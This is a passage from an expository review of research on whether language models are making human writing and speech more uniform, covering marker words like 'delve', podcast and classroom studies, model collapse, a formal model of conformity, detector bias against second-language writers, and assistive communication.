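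Marker words are a good way to measure how many authors use language models. If a word would normally appear in 1% of abstracts but appears in 4%, something new put it into at least 3% of them. That figure is a minimum because many authors use a model without picking up that word. A study in *Science Advances*, reported in Times Higher Education's *ChatGPT drives rise of 'flowery language' in journal abstracts*, used unusual vocabulary to estimate that models had processed at least 13.5% of biomedical abstracts in 2024, or about 200,000 papers. Covid had also changed the vocabulary of medicine, but mostly by adding nouns such as "remdesivir" that came with a new subject. Words like "meticulously" aren't tied to any subject, so a change in what people study is an unlikely explanation for their increase.

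Marker words do not show that writing has become more alike. Suppose authors choose between "examine" and "delve into", and 10% choose "delve into". The chance that two random authors make the same choice is 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%. If "delve into" spreads to half of them, the chance falls to 50%, and authors have become less alike. The chance returns to 82% only if "delve into" reaches 90%. A rare word can become sixteen times as common and still be rare, and at that stage its spread adds variety.

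The words are also an unreliable sign of model use over time. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* found that their use spiked around 2024 and then fell. It cites earlier work showing that several of them dropped sharply in early 2024, once people knew that models used them often, while less conspicuous ones such as "significant" kept rising. Some of the words have also become more common in podcasts, so a paper can contain them even if its author never used a model.

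Bestvater and colleagues counted several such signs on web pages dated after ChatGPT's release. The table gives half-yearly averages per 10,000 words:

| Feature | Early 2023 | Early 2024 | Early 2025 | Early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 words and phrases typical of AI | 11.9 | 25.7 | 24.8 | 26.0 |
| Em dashes | 5.8 | 5.3 | 6.3 | 11.2 |
| Commas before the "and" in a list | 34.0 | 46.3 | 48.4 | 55.5 |
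| "It's not just X, it's Y" | 0.9 | 1.9 | 2.5 | 2.4 |

Use of the listed words had stopped rising by 2024, while em dashes did not rise sharply until 2025. The word list alone is not a reliable measure of model use, because the share of .com pages that the detector flagged rose from 3.8% to 9.4% between early 2024 and 2026. Newer models may overuse different words, and people may delete the well-known ones before they publish. Either would make the word counts fall or level off without making the rest of the prose more varied.

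## Whether people absorb the models' language and feed it back

The third premise requires that people take up the models' habits themselves. Published text can't show whether they have, because a chatbot may have added a word like "delve" that the author would never have chosen. Unscripted speech is better evidence because speakers choose their own words.

### Podcasts before and after ChatGPT

Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues searched podcasts for words that ChatGPT overuses in *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024). The researchers, most of them at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin, released a much larger version of the study in July 2026. They identified the words by having GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo polish human-written abstracts, emails, student essays and other texts, then scoring each word by how much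 more common it was in the edited versions than in the originals. "Delve" ranked at or near the top.

They then gathered 1.4 million English-language podcast episodes from 2017 to April 2026. They kept only episodes in which at least two people took turns speaking, and used a classifier trained on human judgments to discard those that sounded scripted. This left 824,634 episodes, or 737,083 hours of talk. They transcribed every episode with the same speech-recognition program, so that a change of software could not affect the word counts.

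To allow for changes already under way, the researchers used a "synthetic control" to estimate how common each word would have been without ChatGPT. Suppose that before November 2022 the share of episodes containing "delve" rose and fell almost exactly like a blend of two words that ChatGPT doesn't overuse, weighted 60% and 40%. The blend's share after November 2022 then estimates what would have happened to "delve" without ChatGPT, and any gap between the two is ChatGPT's estimated effect. The blend can't include close synonyms, because people might say "delve" instead of a word like "explore", which would lower the blend's share and exaggerate the gap.

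In science and technology podcasts, the share of episodes containing "delve" was about 44% above the control 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's release, with a 95% confidence interval of 22% to 63%. When the researchers ran the same calculation on the comparison words, only about one in a hundred showed a departure as striking. The effect was weaker further from the technology world, and later it reversed:

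| Podcast category | "Delve" 13–18 months after release, against the control | "Delve" by the end of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% | −15% |
| Education | +32% | −11% |
| Business | +31% | −30% |
| Sample of all categories | +9% | −35% |

In sports podcasts the word was 7% below its control 13 to 18 months after the release.

Other words besides "delve" also spread. Of the 36 words with the highest scores, 28 became more common in science and technology podcasts and 8 became less common. Thirteen of the increases and two of the decreases were statistically credible. Yakura and colleagues also tested 28 earlier months as false release dates for ChatGPT and found no acceleration after any of them. This makes it unlikely that ChatGPT had merely picked up words that were already coming into fashion.

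The decline of "delve" resembles the sequence that Han describes, in which a form spreads, starts to sound "AI-like" and drops out of use. The word's use began to fall around mid-2024, when journalists and social media users were discussing it as a sign of machine-written text. But OpenAI also replaced GPT-3.5 with GPT-4o for free users at about that time, and its later models tend to remove "delve" when they edit, so speakers who were only copying the models would have stopped using the word too. However, words that ChatGPT underuses did not become rarer in speech. People therefore seem to pick up words from models without dropping the ones that models avoid, which makes deliberate avoidance the likelier cause.

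*AI与人* (刘, 2026), published in the Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily, reports that more and more people avoid words and sentence patterns that sound machine-made, and describes this as a defense of cultural distinctiveness. But people can only avoid habits they notice. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase", which are ridiculed less than "delve", have kept most of their gains in frequency in podcasts.

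### An experiment with synonyms

The podcast data can't show whether talking to a chatbot is enough to change someone's vocabulary, because speakers might have picked up "delve" from colleagues or from the news. Yakura and colleagues tested this in a preregistered study of 496 native English speakers recruited online.

Each participant played a guessing game in which a chatbot described a picture for them to identify. The researchers had secretly told the chatbot to use one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup", chosen at random for each participant. After each of the 12 rounds, the participant described the picture aloud. After three minutes of arithmetic and pattern puzzles, the participant described nine new pictures aloud for an imaginary human partner, with no chatbot present.

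In these last descriptions, people used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. When they later had to choose between the two words for a picture, 63% of their choices matched the chatbot's word. Only 15 of the 496 people noticed anything odd about its vocabulary, and most of those attributed it to regional or personal style.

Because the researchers assigned the words at random, the chatbot must have caused the difference. The effect outlasted the conversation, but the last test came only minutes after the game, so the study doesn't show whether it would last a week. Yakura and colleagues describe the effect as similar in size to the copying that happens between people. A chatbot differs from a human speaker mainly in that millions of people talk to the same one. In the researchers' simulation of a social network, a well-connected speaker who always used one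 word spread it much further than a randomly chosen speaker who did the same, and the word reached people with no direct link to the source. If real networks behave like this, people who never use a chatbot could still pick up its vocabulary.

### What a few words show about style

Adopting a word was a small change in this experiment, because everyone already knew both "mug" and "cup" and the chatbot only affected which came to mind first. Style also includes sentence structure, the order of an argument and what a writer leaves out, and neither part of the study measured these.

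The podcast method could not have detected a change in grammar. Before counting, the researchers removed common words such as "and" and "the" and reduced the rest to their stems, so "measuring" and "measured" became the same item. This made "She baked every morning and never measured the flour" identical to "She baked every morning, never measuring the flour", which ends in the kind of clause that GPT-4o overuses. They also recorded only whether an episode contained a word, so one "delve" counted the same as twenty.

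Yakura and colleagues raise concerns about homogenization, but they measured the spread of words and not the differences between speakers, so their study doesn't show that speakers grew more alike. The spread of a rare word can add variety at first, as with "delve" in research papers. The study is the best available evidence that people absorb some of what models write. There is much less evidence that people come to build sentences and arguments as models do. In the essay experiment by Padmakumar and He, the writers' own sentences grew no more alike during a session with a model.

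### A month after the chatbot is gone

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *When ChatGPT is gone*, followed people for longer. They brought 61 students to a laboratory for seven days and gave them two creative tasks a day: listing unusual uses for an object within three minutes, and inventing features for a product. Everyone worked alone on the first and last days. On the five days between, 31 of the students used ChatGPT and the other 30 kept working alone. A month later the students answered one more question, about uses for a sponge.

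The students who had ChatGPT produced ideas that raters scored as more novel and more useful, but the advantage mostly disappeared once they worked alone again. The similarity of their ideas didn't disappear. The researchers measured it by converting answers to embeddings and averaging their cosine similarity:

| Time | Students who had used ChatGPT | Students who had not |
|---|---|---|
| First day, no chatbot | 0.35 | 0.36 |
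| About a month later, no chatbot | 0.39 | 0.33 |

The result is striking, but the study was small. The last test used only one object, a sponge, so the result may reflect something particular to sponges as much as how the students think. The students were presumably free to use chatbots during the intervening month, and those who had just spent a week with one may have used them more than the others did. Embeddings mostly reflect meaning, so the study is evidence about the students' ideas, not their words or grammar.

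Other experiments have given similar but inconclusive results. *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) combined 61 results from 19 studies that compared people working with and without generative AI, and found that people who used it produced ideas, designs and texts that were more alike in meaning. The conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous*, puts the effect at about a third of a standard deviation, which is small. A few of the studies also tested people on a new task afterwards, and their answers still seemed more alike. The two researchers told Dolan (2026), in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*, that this part of the evidence is preliminary.

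### The loop through training data

When people publish text they wrote with a chatbot, or after picking up its habits, that text can end up in the training data of later models. The extreme outcome is model collapse, a term Ilia Shumailov and colleagues popularized in a 2024 paper in *Nature*. They found that models trained repeatedly on the output of earlier models get worse and lose the rare parts of the original data.

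Rare forms disappear first because each new model learns from a limited sample. Suppose an unusual construction, such as the Irish "I'm after making", appears in one of every 1,000 sentences that a model writes, and the next model trains on 1,000 of those sentences. The chance that none of them contains the construction is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%. If that happens, the second model has no examples to learn from, and neither does a third model trained only on the second's output. A construction that appears in every tenth sentence would almost certainly be in the sample. Real training collections are far larger, so chance alone would remove only much rarer forms, but software that favors likely words speeds up the loss.

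Researchers have used the term for several different problems. *Context Collapse* (2026) lists the competing definitions, which include any loss of accuracy compared with training on real data, slower improvement as data is added, and the disappearance of rare cases. The last of these matters most for linguistic diversity. Yet most follow-up work measures overall performance, and a model could lose an uncommon construction with almost no effect on its average score.

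Findings since 2024 on model performance are less alarming than the term "model collapse" suggests. According to *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), collapse is inevitable when each model trains only on synthetic text (text written by other models). The problem shrinks if developers keep the real text and add synthetic text to it.

Findings on mixtures of natural and synthetic text are less consistent. An earlier experiment with a small model found that training data containing just 1% synthetic text could do damage. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) tested mixtures at a much larger scale and found no deterioration when models trained on natural text combined with text that another model had rephrased. Synthetic text in the style of a textbook did produce patterns like collapse. The tests covered only one round of training, so they can't show the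 effects of repeated rounds.

The effect of synthetic data also depends on the training method. *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) proves, for a simple statistical model, that mixing in synthetic data can halt improvement and that training in two stages avoids this. In the experiments in *ForTIFAI* (2025), it took more than 2.3 times as much synthetic data for collapse to begin when training skipped the words that the model already predicted with very high confidence.

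Most of these remedies need a supply of text that people wrote without a model's influence. Yakura and colleagues argue that human language can no longer serve as an independent reference point, because people's speech now includes words they got from chatbots. That seems too strong on present evidence, since a few dozen words are a small part of anyone's speech. Text from before 2022 also remains available, although a model trained only on it would lack the slang people have invented since.

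Models' language can also feed back into new models without passing through people. Developers often train a smaller "student" model on a stronger model's answers, as *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) describes, and AI systems supply much of the feedback used in tuning. Tuning accounts for much of the chatbots' distinctive grammar, so this shorter route may do more than anything users publish to keep one generation of models sounding like the last.

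### A mathematical model of the loop

Thejaswi and colleagues model how far idealized writers would converge if this feedback loop kept running. They treat a style as a set of proportions (a probability distribution). Suppose that Ann and Ben have only two ways to join a pair of thoughts, with "and" or with a full stop. Ann prefers to use "and" 80% of the time (0.8, 0.2), Ben prefers to use it 20% of the time (0.2, 0.8), and the chatbot uses each way half the time (0.5, 0.5).

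If the pressure to conform, λ, is one half, each writer's target is halfway between their preferred style and the chatbot's, at (0.65, 0.35) for Ann and (0.35, 0.65) for Ben. If the speed of adapting, α, is also one half, Ann's share of "and" falls from 0.8 to 0.725, then to about 0.69 and 0.67, and settles at 0.65.

Thejaswi and colleagues measure how far apart two styles p and q are with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares each with their midpoint m:

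JS(p, q) = ½ × sum of p × ln(p ÷ m) + ½ × sum of q × ln(q ÷ m)

The sums run over all the forms, and the units are called nats. Identical styles score 0, and styles with no form in common score about 0.693. Ann and Ben's midpoint is (0.5, 0.5). Their preferences mirror each other, so both halves of the formula give the same number:

before: 0.8 × ln(1.6) + 0.2 × ln(0.4) = 0.193

after: 0.65 × ln(1.3) + 0.35 × ln(0.7) = 0.046

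The gap between the two shares has halved, from 0.6 to 0.3, but the divergence has fallen by about three-quarters, because for similar styles divergence grows roughly with the square of the gap. Reports of lost diversity can therefore give different figures for the same change, depending on which measure they use.

The outcome also depends on what the developer does with the writers' text. The table keeps λ at one half throughout:

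| Arrangement | Ann settles at | Ben settles at | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | (0.80, 0.20) | (0.20, 0.80) | 0.193 |
| Shared chatbot that never changes | (0.65, 0.35) | (0.35, 0.65) | 0.046 |
| Shared chatbot retrained on both equally | (0.65, 0.35) | (0.35, 0.65) | 0.046 |
| Personal chatbots, retrained half on their owner's text and half on everyone's | (0.70, 0.30) | (0.30, 0.70) | 0.082 |
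| Personal chatbots, retrained on their owner's text only | (0.80, 0.20) | (0.20, 0.80) | 0.193 |

Retraining the shared chatbot makes no difference here, because the average of Ann's and Ben's styles is already the chatbot's own. It does matter when people conform to different degrees. Suppose Ben's λ is 0.9 and Ann's is still 0.5. With an unchanging chatbot, Ann uses "and" 65% of the time and Ben 47%. With retraining, the chatbot drifts to 70%, Ann settles at 75% and Ben at 65%, so the gap narrows from 18 points to 10. The shared norm moves towards Ann because she feeds back more of her own style, and Ben follows it because he conforms more. In the model, the people who conform least have the most influence on everyone else's polished prose.

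Thejaswi and colleagues also simulated 100 writers choosing among ten forms over 200 rounds. Diversity fell in every setup and then leveled off. It fell faster and further with a shared chatbot that was retrained than with one that stayed the same. With personal chatbots, the final divergence was 0.057 when they were retrained on everyone's text and 0.171 when each was retrained only on its owner's. The higher figure is closer to the splintering that Trott imagined.

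In this model, λ runs from 0 to 1, so a writer can ignore the chatbot or move towards it but never away from it. The model therefore leaves out people who drop a word because it sounds like a machine, as happened with "delve", and it probably overstates convergence for any habit that becomes notorious.

### Why sensible choices can add up to too much conformity

In the examples so far, somebody else fixed the pressure to conform. Thejaswi and colleagues then let each writer choose λ by weighing three things: the benefit of being close to the norm (b), such as clarity or a reviewer's approval; the cost of departing from one's preferred style (c); and the value of standing out from other writers (θ). If everyone has the same b, c and θ, each writer does best by choosing

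λ = (b − θ) ÷ (b − θ + c)

while the group as a whole would do best with

λ = (b − 2θ) ÷ (b − 2θ + c)

Negative values of b − θ and b − 2θ count as zero. The group's formula contains 2θ because a contrast between two writers benefits both of them. When Ann gives up a distinctive habit, Ben stands out less from her, but Ann has no reason to take his loss into account. Even a writer who refuses to conform loses something as the others drift towards the norm.

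If b = 3, c = 1 and θ = 1, each writer's best individual choice is λ = 2/3, which keeps a third of their distinctiveness, although everyone would be better off at λ = 1/2, keeping half. Thejaswi and colleagues call the ratio of diversity at the group's best choice to diversity at the individual choices the "price of monoculture", which here is (1/2)² ÷ (1/3)² = 2.25. With b = 2, each writer's best individual choice is λ = 1/2, but the group would do best if nobody conformed at all, and the price is 4.

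The price is 1, meaning no loss, when people place no value on standing out, because conformity is then useful standardization, as with a common spelling. The calculation leaves out readers, who may enjoy variety without writing anything themselves. Including them would lower the group's best λ further.

These results come from theory and simulations, and the models haven't been fitted to data. The formulas assume that each writer picks one level of conformity and keeps it, that rewards follow a particular mathematical shape, and that one writer's departures from the norm are unrelated to another's. (Ann's and Ben's departures are exact opposites, so the formulas for the price don't apply to them.) The formulas also leave out the influence of colleagues, books and teachers. Thejaswi and colleagues prove that the price can never exceed (1 + θ ÷ c)². This limit depends on how much people value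 standing out compared with how much they lose by giving up their own style, and nobody has measured either.

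## Education: learning to write among machine-written examples

In Thejaswi and colleagues' mathematical model, every writer starts with a preferred style. Real students are still forming theirs. If they form it by reading varied examples and making their own choices, a chatbot that gives them examples similar to one another and makes the choices for them could harm them more than it harms an adult who already writes well. Studying learners is therefore a good way to test the premise that the lost variation was useful to somebody.

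### How students learn to write for different readers

Students have to learn many kinds of writing. *Writing to learn or learning to write?* (Reinhart, 2025) lists business memos, lab reports, argumentative essays and client presentations, each with its own features. Beginners tend to start with a conversational style, full of "I", "think" and "can't", and move gradually towards denser prose. *Students' Statistics Writing Before and After the Emergence of Large Language Models* (Colando, Franke and colleagues, 2026) describes three stages of this development. Students first write down what they know, then learn to use writing to work out what they think, and finally learn to adapt the text to an imagined reader.

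Suppose a student has analyzed a city's bike rentals and must explain the results to the rental company. She has to decide whether to begin with the rain or the weekends, whether to use the word "regression", and how sure to sound. Each decision gives her practice in choosing a register. If she pastes her numbers into a chatbot and asks for a report, the chatbot makes those decisions and she sees only the result.

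A model's text will probably be dense, whoever the reader is. Reinhart and colleagues argue that tuning limits a model's ability to imitate other styles and can leave its text unsuited to the genre. In Carnegie Mellon University's *Is It Human, or Is It AI?*, Reinhart says this matters more for students than for professionals, because a professional can adapt the text to its audience, while a student still learning to write for that audience may not notice the mismatch. Michael Laudenbach, who worked on the same study, warns in Architecture and Governance's *Experts Find the Pen is Mightier than the Data* that students might conclude that AI writing is good writing.

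A student who imitates GPT-3.5 is practicing a style that neither beginners nor experts use. In *Developing Students' Statistical Expertise Through Writing in the Age of AI*, DeLuca, Reinhart and colleagues (2025) compared machine-written introductions to data reports with introductions by students and published researchers. The students were emphatic and wrote about people and concrete actions, while the researchers were more abstract. GPT-3.5's introductions had more nouns and longer words, and varied less in how confident they sounded.

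The distinction between experts and learners is plausible, but it is based on teachers' knowledge of how students develop. None of these studies gave both groups the same machine-written draft to see who could fix it.

### Student writing since ChatGPT

Each semester, students in an introductory statistics course at Carnegie Mellon write up a regression analysis on one of four topics. Colando and colleagues collected 1,619 of these reports from 2021 to 2025. They trained a classifier on the reports written before ChatGPT, articles by professional statisticians, and academic text from four language models, including GPT-5 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. The classifier used 66 grammatical features and could tell the three groups apart with 99.5% accuracy. The researchers then used it to classify the reports from 2024 and 2025.

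The later reports were closer to both professional and model writing, but the students seem to have copied only the models. Present participles such as "analyzing" rose by 0.93 standard deviations and average word length by 0.89. Two features typical of professional writing, "be" as a main verb and passives with no agent, became rarer. Colando and colleagues conclude that students may sound more expert only as a side effect of sounding like models. The verb "underscore" never appears in the 691 reports from before ChatGPT but appears 35 times in the 758 from 2024 and 2025.

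The researchers also cut each report into fifths. The table gives the average probability, according to the classifier, that each fifth belongs with the student reports from before ChatGPT:

| Part of the report | 2021–2022 | 2024–2025 | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduction | 32.6% | 26.9% | −5.7 |
| Data | 91.5% | 85.6% | −5.9 |
| Methods | 97.2% | 93.5% | −3.7 |
| Results | 94.3% | 87.5% | −6.8 |
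| Discussion | 75.2% | 61.0% | −14.2 |

Colando and colleagues say that introductions and conclusions changed most, because the figures for those two sections fell by the largest percentages of their starting values. In percentage points, only the drop for conclusions stands out. Introductions already differed from the rest of a student's report before ChatGPT. Losing practice at writing conclusions matters because that is where a writer explains what the numbers mean. The researchers suspect that students feel unsure how to write introductions and conclusions or think the statistics in the middle matter more.

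The models in this comparison were continuing research papers from many fields, so students who seem to write like a model may partly be writing like researchers. But that would not easily explain why "underscore" suddenly appeared.

In *Style, Sentiment, and Quality of Undergraduate Writing in the AI Era*, Mak and Walasek (2025) found a similar shift in 4,820 reports by 2,000 psychology undergraduates in Britain between 2016 and 2025. After ChatGPT's release, the reports became more formal than earlier trends predicted. They also became more positive in tone, regardless of topic or whether the results were statistically significant. When Mak and Walasek had GPT models rewrite reports from before ChatGPT, the rewrites resembled the later reports. No student disclosed using AI, despite clear guidelines.

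Marker words such as "delve" surged until 2024 and fell in 2025. Mak and Walasek think students may have been hiding signs of AI use. But, as with podcasts, changes in the models could also explain part of the fall.

Grades and examiners' feedback did not change. Style may matter little to grades, or examiners may have raised their expectations as polished prose became common. In the University of Warwick's *Positive & Polished*, Mak says the more positive tone raises concerns about AI homogenizing students' voices. But the analysis followed whole cohorts, and a change in a cohort's average doesn't show that its members' writing became more alike.

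*How Large Language Models Are Changing MOOC Essay Answers* (Leppänen, Aunimo and colleagues, 2025) examines 56,878 answers by 3,582 people taking a free online course on AI ethics. It compares answers from before ChatGPT's release with those from at least a year after. The average answer grew from about 150 words to 230, and "delve" and "foster" became ten times as common. The type-token ratio, which is the number of different words divided by the total number of words, fell from 0.617 to 0.577, but the longer answers could explain the drop.

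The same results suggest that the answers became less uniform in some respects. The standard deviation of their length rose from 104 to 171 words, and that of the type-token ratio from 0.091 to 0.113. Writing can vary more in a class where only some students use a chatbot than in one where nobody does. The difference between users and non-users would disappear if everyone used the same chatbot in the same way.

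### What happens if everyone uses the same model

Inoshita, Omura and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?*, simulated that situation. They took 1,375 student essays on car-free cities or the US Electoral College and had GPT-5-mini revise each one in three ways. The first request was simply to improve the essay. The second asked for a stronger argument, counterarguments with replies, and better links between paragraphs. The third told the model to rewrite the essay in its own way. GPT-5 then scored the originals and revisions for quality and for five aspects of structure, and the researchers measured how far the scores had bunched together:

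homogenization = 1 − (variance after revision ÷ variance before)

For the links between ideas, the simple request cut the standard deviation from 0.47 to 0.22. The result is 1 − (0.22² ÷ 0.47²), or 0.78, which means that 78% of the variance disappeared. The table gives the change in variance for each aspect:

| Aspect of structure | "Improve" | Specific advice | "Rewrite in your own way" |
|---|---|---|---|
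| Links between ideas | −78% | −68% | −69% |
| Originality of structure | −36% | −29% | −52% |
| Depth of argument | −47% | +89% | −52% |
| Range of viewpoints | +30% | +4% | +46% |
| Movement between abstract and concrete | +36% | +41% | +31% |

The first three rows hold for both essay topics. The last two do not, so the apparent gains in variety there are less reliable.

Quality scores rose from 2.69 out of 6 to between 4.23 and 4.74. With the simple request, the third of essays with the weakest links between ideas rose from 2.09 to 4.07, while the strongest third rose only from 3.49 to 4.12. The gap between the two groups shrank from 1.40 to 0.05. Few teachers would want to preserve badly connected paragraphs, but without those differences a teacher reading the revised essays could no longer tell who needed help. Reinhart lists exposing students' misconceptions to the teacher as one purpose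 of a writing assignment.

Inoshita and colleagues also conclude that the user's request determines whether a model homogenizes writing, because specific advice made the essays more varied in depth. But nearly all the original essays were shallow, so they had little variety in depth to lose. The idea of asking for counterarguments also came from the researchers rather than the students, and a student who knows to ask for them has already learned part of what the assignment teaches.

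No student took part in the revisions, so the study cannot show what happens when students reject changes or restore sentences. GPT-5 also did the scoring, and earlier research has found that models tend to favor machine-written text. This possible bias casts more doubt on the rise in quality than on the fall in variance.

Student and machine-written essays also differ in how they address readers. In *Does ChatGPT write like a student?*, Jiang and Hyland (2024) compared 145 essays by British students with 145 that GPT-4 wrote on the same topics. They counted the devices writers use to involve the reader openly, such as questions, "we", instructions and personal asides. The students used 16.99 per 1,000 words and GPT-4 used 5.40. The students asked 134 questions and GPT-4 asked 6. One student wrote, "Should they have the right to 'buy' themselves a baby? I think so." The students made 91 personal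 asides, such as "hopefully in the near future", and GPT-4 made none.

The students also differed more from one another. On a measure where 0 means that all the essays use these devices at the same rate, GPT-4's essays scored 0.22 and the students' 0.46. Jiang and Hyland caution that using more of these devices doesn't necessarily make an essay better. The student essays are old, and students' habits may have changed since they were written. One describes the completion of the Channel Tunnel, which opened in 1994, as still to come.

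Variety matters most directly in college admission essays, because admissions officers read them to tell applicants apart. Inoshita and colleagues describe a study of 2,200 such essays in which Moon, Green and Kushlev found that each human essay added to the pool contributed more new ideas than each added GPT-4 essay. Changing the prompts and settings did not remove the concern that widespread use would reduce variety. Johnson, Duckworth and Green found a similar narrowing of ideas in real applicants' statements. An applicant with an unusual story loses a practical advantage when their essay resembles many others.

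### Students writing in a second language

Many students have good reasons to want a model's help. In *Rethinking AI in writing pedagogy*, Hyland (2026) says models can show second-language writers how to organize a text and polish its grammar. Kendro and colleagues cite a study in which students in Hong Kong used a wider and more sophisticated vocabulary when they translated with ChatGPT. They also cite research showing that the gap between abstracts by native and non-native English speakers narrowed after chatbots arrived, although jargon made the abstracts harder to read. The writers' own vocabulary may not have grown in either case, but the finished text reaches readers who might have dismissed the original for its mistakes.

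Help with the language can also lead to fairer treatment. If a grader marks down an economics essay for missing articles such as "the", adding them lets the student be graded on the economics. Most of the variation this removes is errors, but some is traces of the student's first language that the student might have preferred to keep. When a chatbot rewrites the whole paragraph, the student can't easily correct the errors and keep those traces.

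The effect of AI help on students' writing seems to depend on the kind of help. In a trial of 150 Chinese university students reviewed by Inoshita and colleagues, those who used ChatGPT got higher writing scores than those who used an older feedback program or neither tool. But the students' image of the second-language writer they hoped to become grew weaker. In another trial, 459 German secondary students who received feedback from GPT-3.5 revised their texts more and felt more motivated. Feedback leaves students to choose their own words, so it should standardize their language less than machine-written text does, though neither trial tested this.

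Hyland argues that teachers should use AI to help second-language writers participate more fully in academic life, not only to hide inequality by smoothing their prose. The smoothing may still be useful to a student with an assignment due the next day.

### Detectors and false accusations

AI detectors can work against students who are not native English speakers. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for the TOEFL, a test of English, and on 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors wrongly classed about 61% of the TOEFL essays as machine-written and made almost no mistakes with the American ones. The detectors treated predictable wording as a sign of machine writing, and people with a smaller vocabulary tend to choose more predictable words.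 When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, the share wrongly flagged fell to about 12%.

AI detectors give students who write honestly in simple English an incentive to use a language model, because doing so can reduce their risk of being accused of using one. This pushes them towards the models' vocabulary.

Those detectors date from early 2023, and detector companies have since reported much lower error rates for second-language writers. Still, a low error rate for all students together can hide a high one for second-language writers. Suppose one student in twenty writes in a second language, and a detector wrongly flags 10% of their essays but only 0.5% of everyone else's. Its overall error rate is 0.05 × 10% + 0.95 × 0.5%, or just under 1%, even though it wrongly flags second-language writers at twenty times the rate of other students. Open Pangram's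 record of flagging about 1% of old web pages also doesn't show how often it would wrongly flag learners' essays. A college needs the error rate for its own second-language writers, measured on the detector version it uses now.

*More human than human?* (Zhang and Crosthwaite, 2025) says that doubts about accuracy still keep AI detectors out of use in many places. But teachers and classmates can accuse a student of using AI without any software. *'OMG! You used AI'* (Mohale, Sevnarayan and colleagues, 2025) discusses suspicion of AI use as a matter of linguistic stigma.

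### Templates, old and new

Schools standardized students' writing long before chatbots. Mintz (2026), in *Learning to Write Like AI and Then Beyond It*, complains that schools teach the five-paragraph essay and the research-paper template as abstract rules, which students can recite and still write mechanically. Jiang and Hyland note that textbooks and teachers generally advise students against addressing the reader as "you". So a strict teacher would have removed some of what a chatbot removes too. Teaching a standard form is also useful, because students who don't grow up with it need it for exams and jobs.

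Students who use a template still have to write their own sentences. The Carnegie Mellon course gives everyone a sample report and deducts three points for each sentence or phrase copied almost word for word, so students learn the form by putting it into their own words. They lose that practice when a chatbot supplies both the form and the words.

Hyland suggests that teachers have students compare a chatbot's essay with their own, or revise the chatbot's essay by adding opinions, doubts and direct appeals to the reader. This would train learners to notice when a model's text doesn't suit its audience, a skill they lack in Reinhart's account. In Newcomb's *Is AI making everyone's writing the same?* (2026), Stephen Aguilar, who studies educational technology at the University of Southern California, similarly proposes that teachers and students question AI output together.

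Colando and colleagues propose short assignments on the parts of writing that students seem to hand over to chatbots. A teacher might supply a dataset and results and ask only for an introduction that explains why the problem matters, what researchers know, what is missing and how the analysis helps. They also suggest oral exams, though they acknowledge that these take a lot of staff time and make some students anxious. They cite research from 2011, before students had chatbots, in which explicit instruction and practice with sentence patterns improved scientific writing.

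Hyland points out that a grading rubric that rewards clarity and coherence will reward machine-written text, and proposes giving more weight to reasoning and to how well the writer responds to an audience. Otherwise, students who take risks with their style could get lower marks than students who hand in a chatbot's more conventional prose.

### Effects on style and effects on learning

Writing like a model and learning less are separate effects, and a student can show either one without the other. Colando and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who wrote without ChatGPT were more likely to report thinking deeply, making a mental effort and paying steady attention. If those reports are accurate, outsourcing writing to a chatbot makes people think less, and it would do so even if every chatbot had a different style. This harm therefore doesn't by itself support the argument about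 linguistic diversity.

The harm that depends on homogenization is that students might learn a narrower range of styles because the examples around them are alike. No study described here tests this directly. Researchers have measured what students submit, but they can't tell from a submission what its writer could do alone. Mak and Walasek had more than two reports per student on average, but students could have used a chatbot for any written after 2022.

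Nobody has yet measured whether relying on chatbots through school or university leaves students able to write in fewer registers on their own. Nor has anyone followed children who have had chatbots since they first learned to write. Hyland calls for long-term studies, as do Colando and colleagues. A useful study would ask students to write a report, a letter of complaint and a speech by hand at the start and end of a degree, and compare heavy users of chatbots with light ones. It would have to allow for the students' ability at the start, since weaker writers may use chatbots most.

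## Accessibility: assistive communication, plain language and being understood

A student who lets a chatbot write a report gives up some practice at writing. But without a model's help, someone who can't speak may say less or say it too late, and someone who can't follow a hospital letter may misunderstand it. The help these people get counts against the argument that models leave people worse off. Disabled people can still lose something when a model chooses their words, especially if those are the only words other people hear from them.

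### Typing to speak

Augmentative and alternative communication (AAC) covers the devices and symbols that people use when they can't rely on speech. Many AAC users type into a device that reads the words aloud. They compose about 12 to 18 words a minute, while other people speak about 125 to 185, according to research cited in *Why So Serious?* (Weinberg, Kadoma and colleagues, 2024). Some are far slower, and *It's Complicated* (Frisch, Wade and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of 2 words a minute. A ten-word reply takes 4 seconds to say at 150 words a minute, but 40 seconds to compose at 15 and five minutes at 2. People with little movement may select letters with their eyes or a single switch, and some switch systems need several presses for each letter.

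AAC devices have predicted letters and words for years, and language models can now predict whole sentences. *Using Large Language Models to Accelerate Communication* (2023) describes a system in which people type heavily abbreviated text and a model expands it. Two people with ALS, a disease that destroys muscle control, typed with their eyes 29% to 60% faster than with older methods. Nineteen people without disabilities who typed by hand also made fewer movements, but their speed changed little. The benefit seems greatest when each keystroke takes a lot of effort.

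In an earlier study, *The less I type, the better* (2023), Valencia, Cave and colleagues asked 12 AAC users to try a language model's suggestions for extending short replies, answering questions about themselves and asking for help. If a friend asked how things were going and the user typed "OK", the model might offer "It's going pretty OK", "I'm doing well, thanks", "I'm pretty good" and "Not bad, how are you". None of these keeps the curtness of "OK", which a tired or annoyed person might have meant. The participants expected such phrases to save time and effort but wanted them to match their own style.

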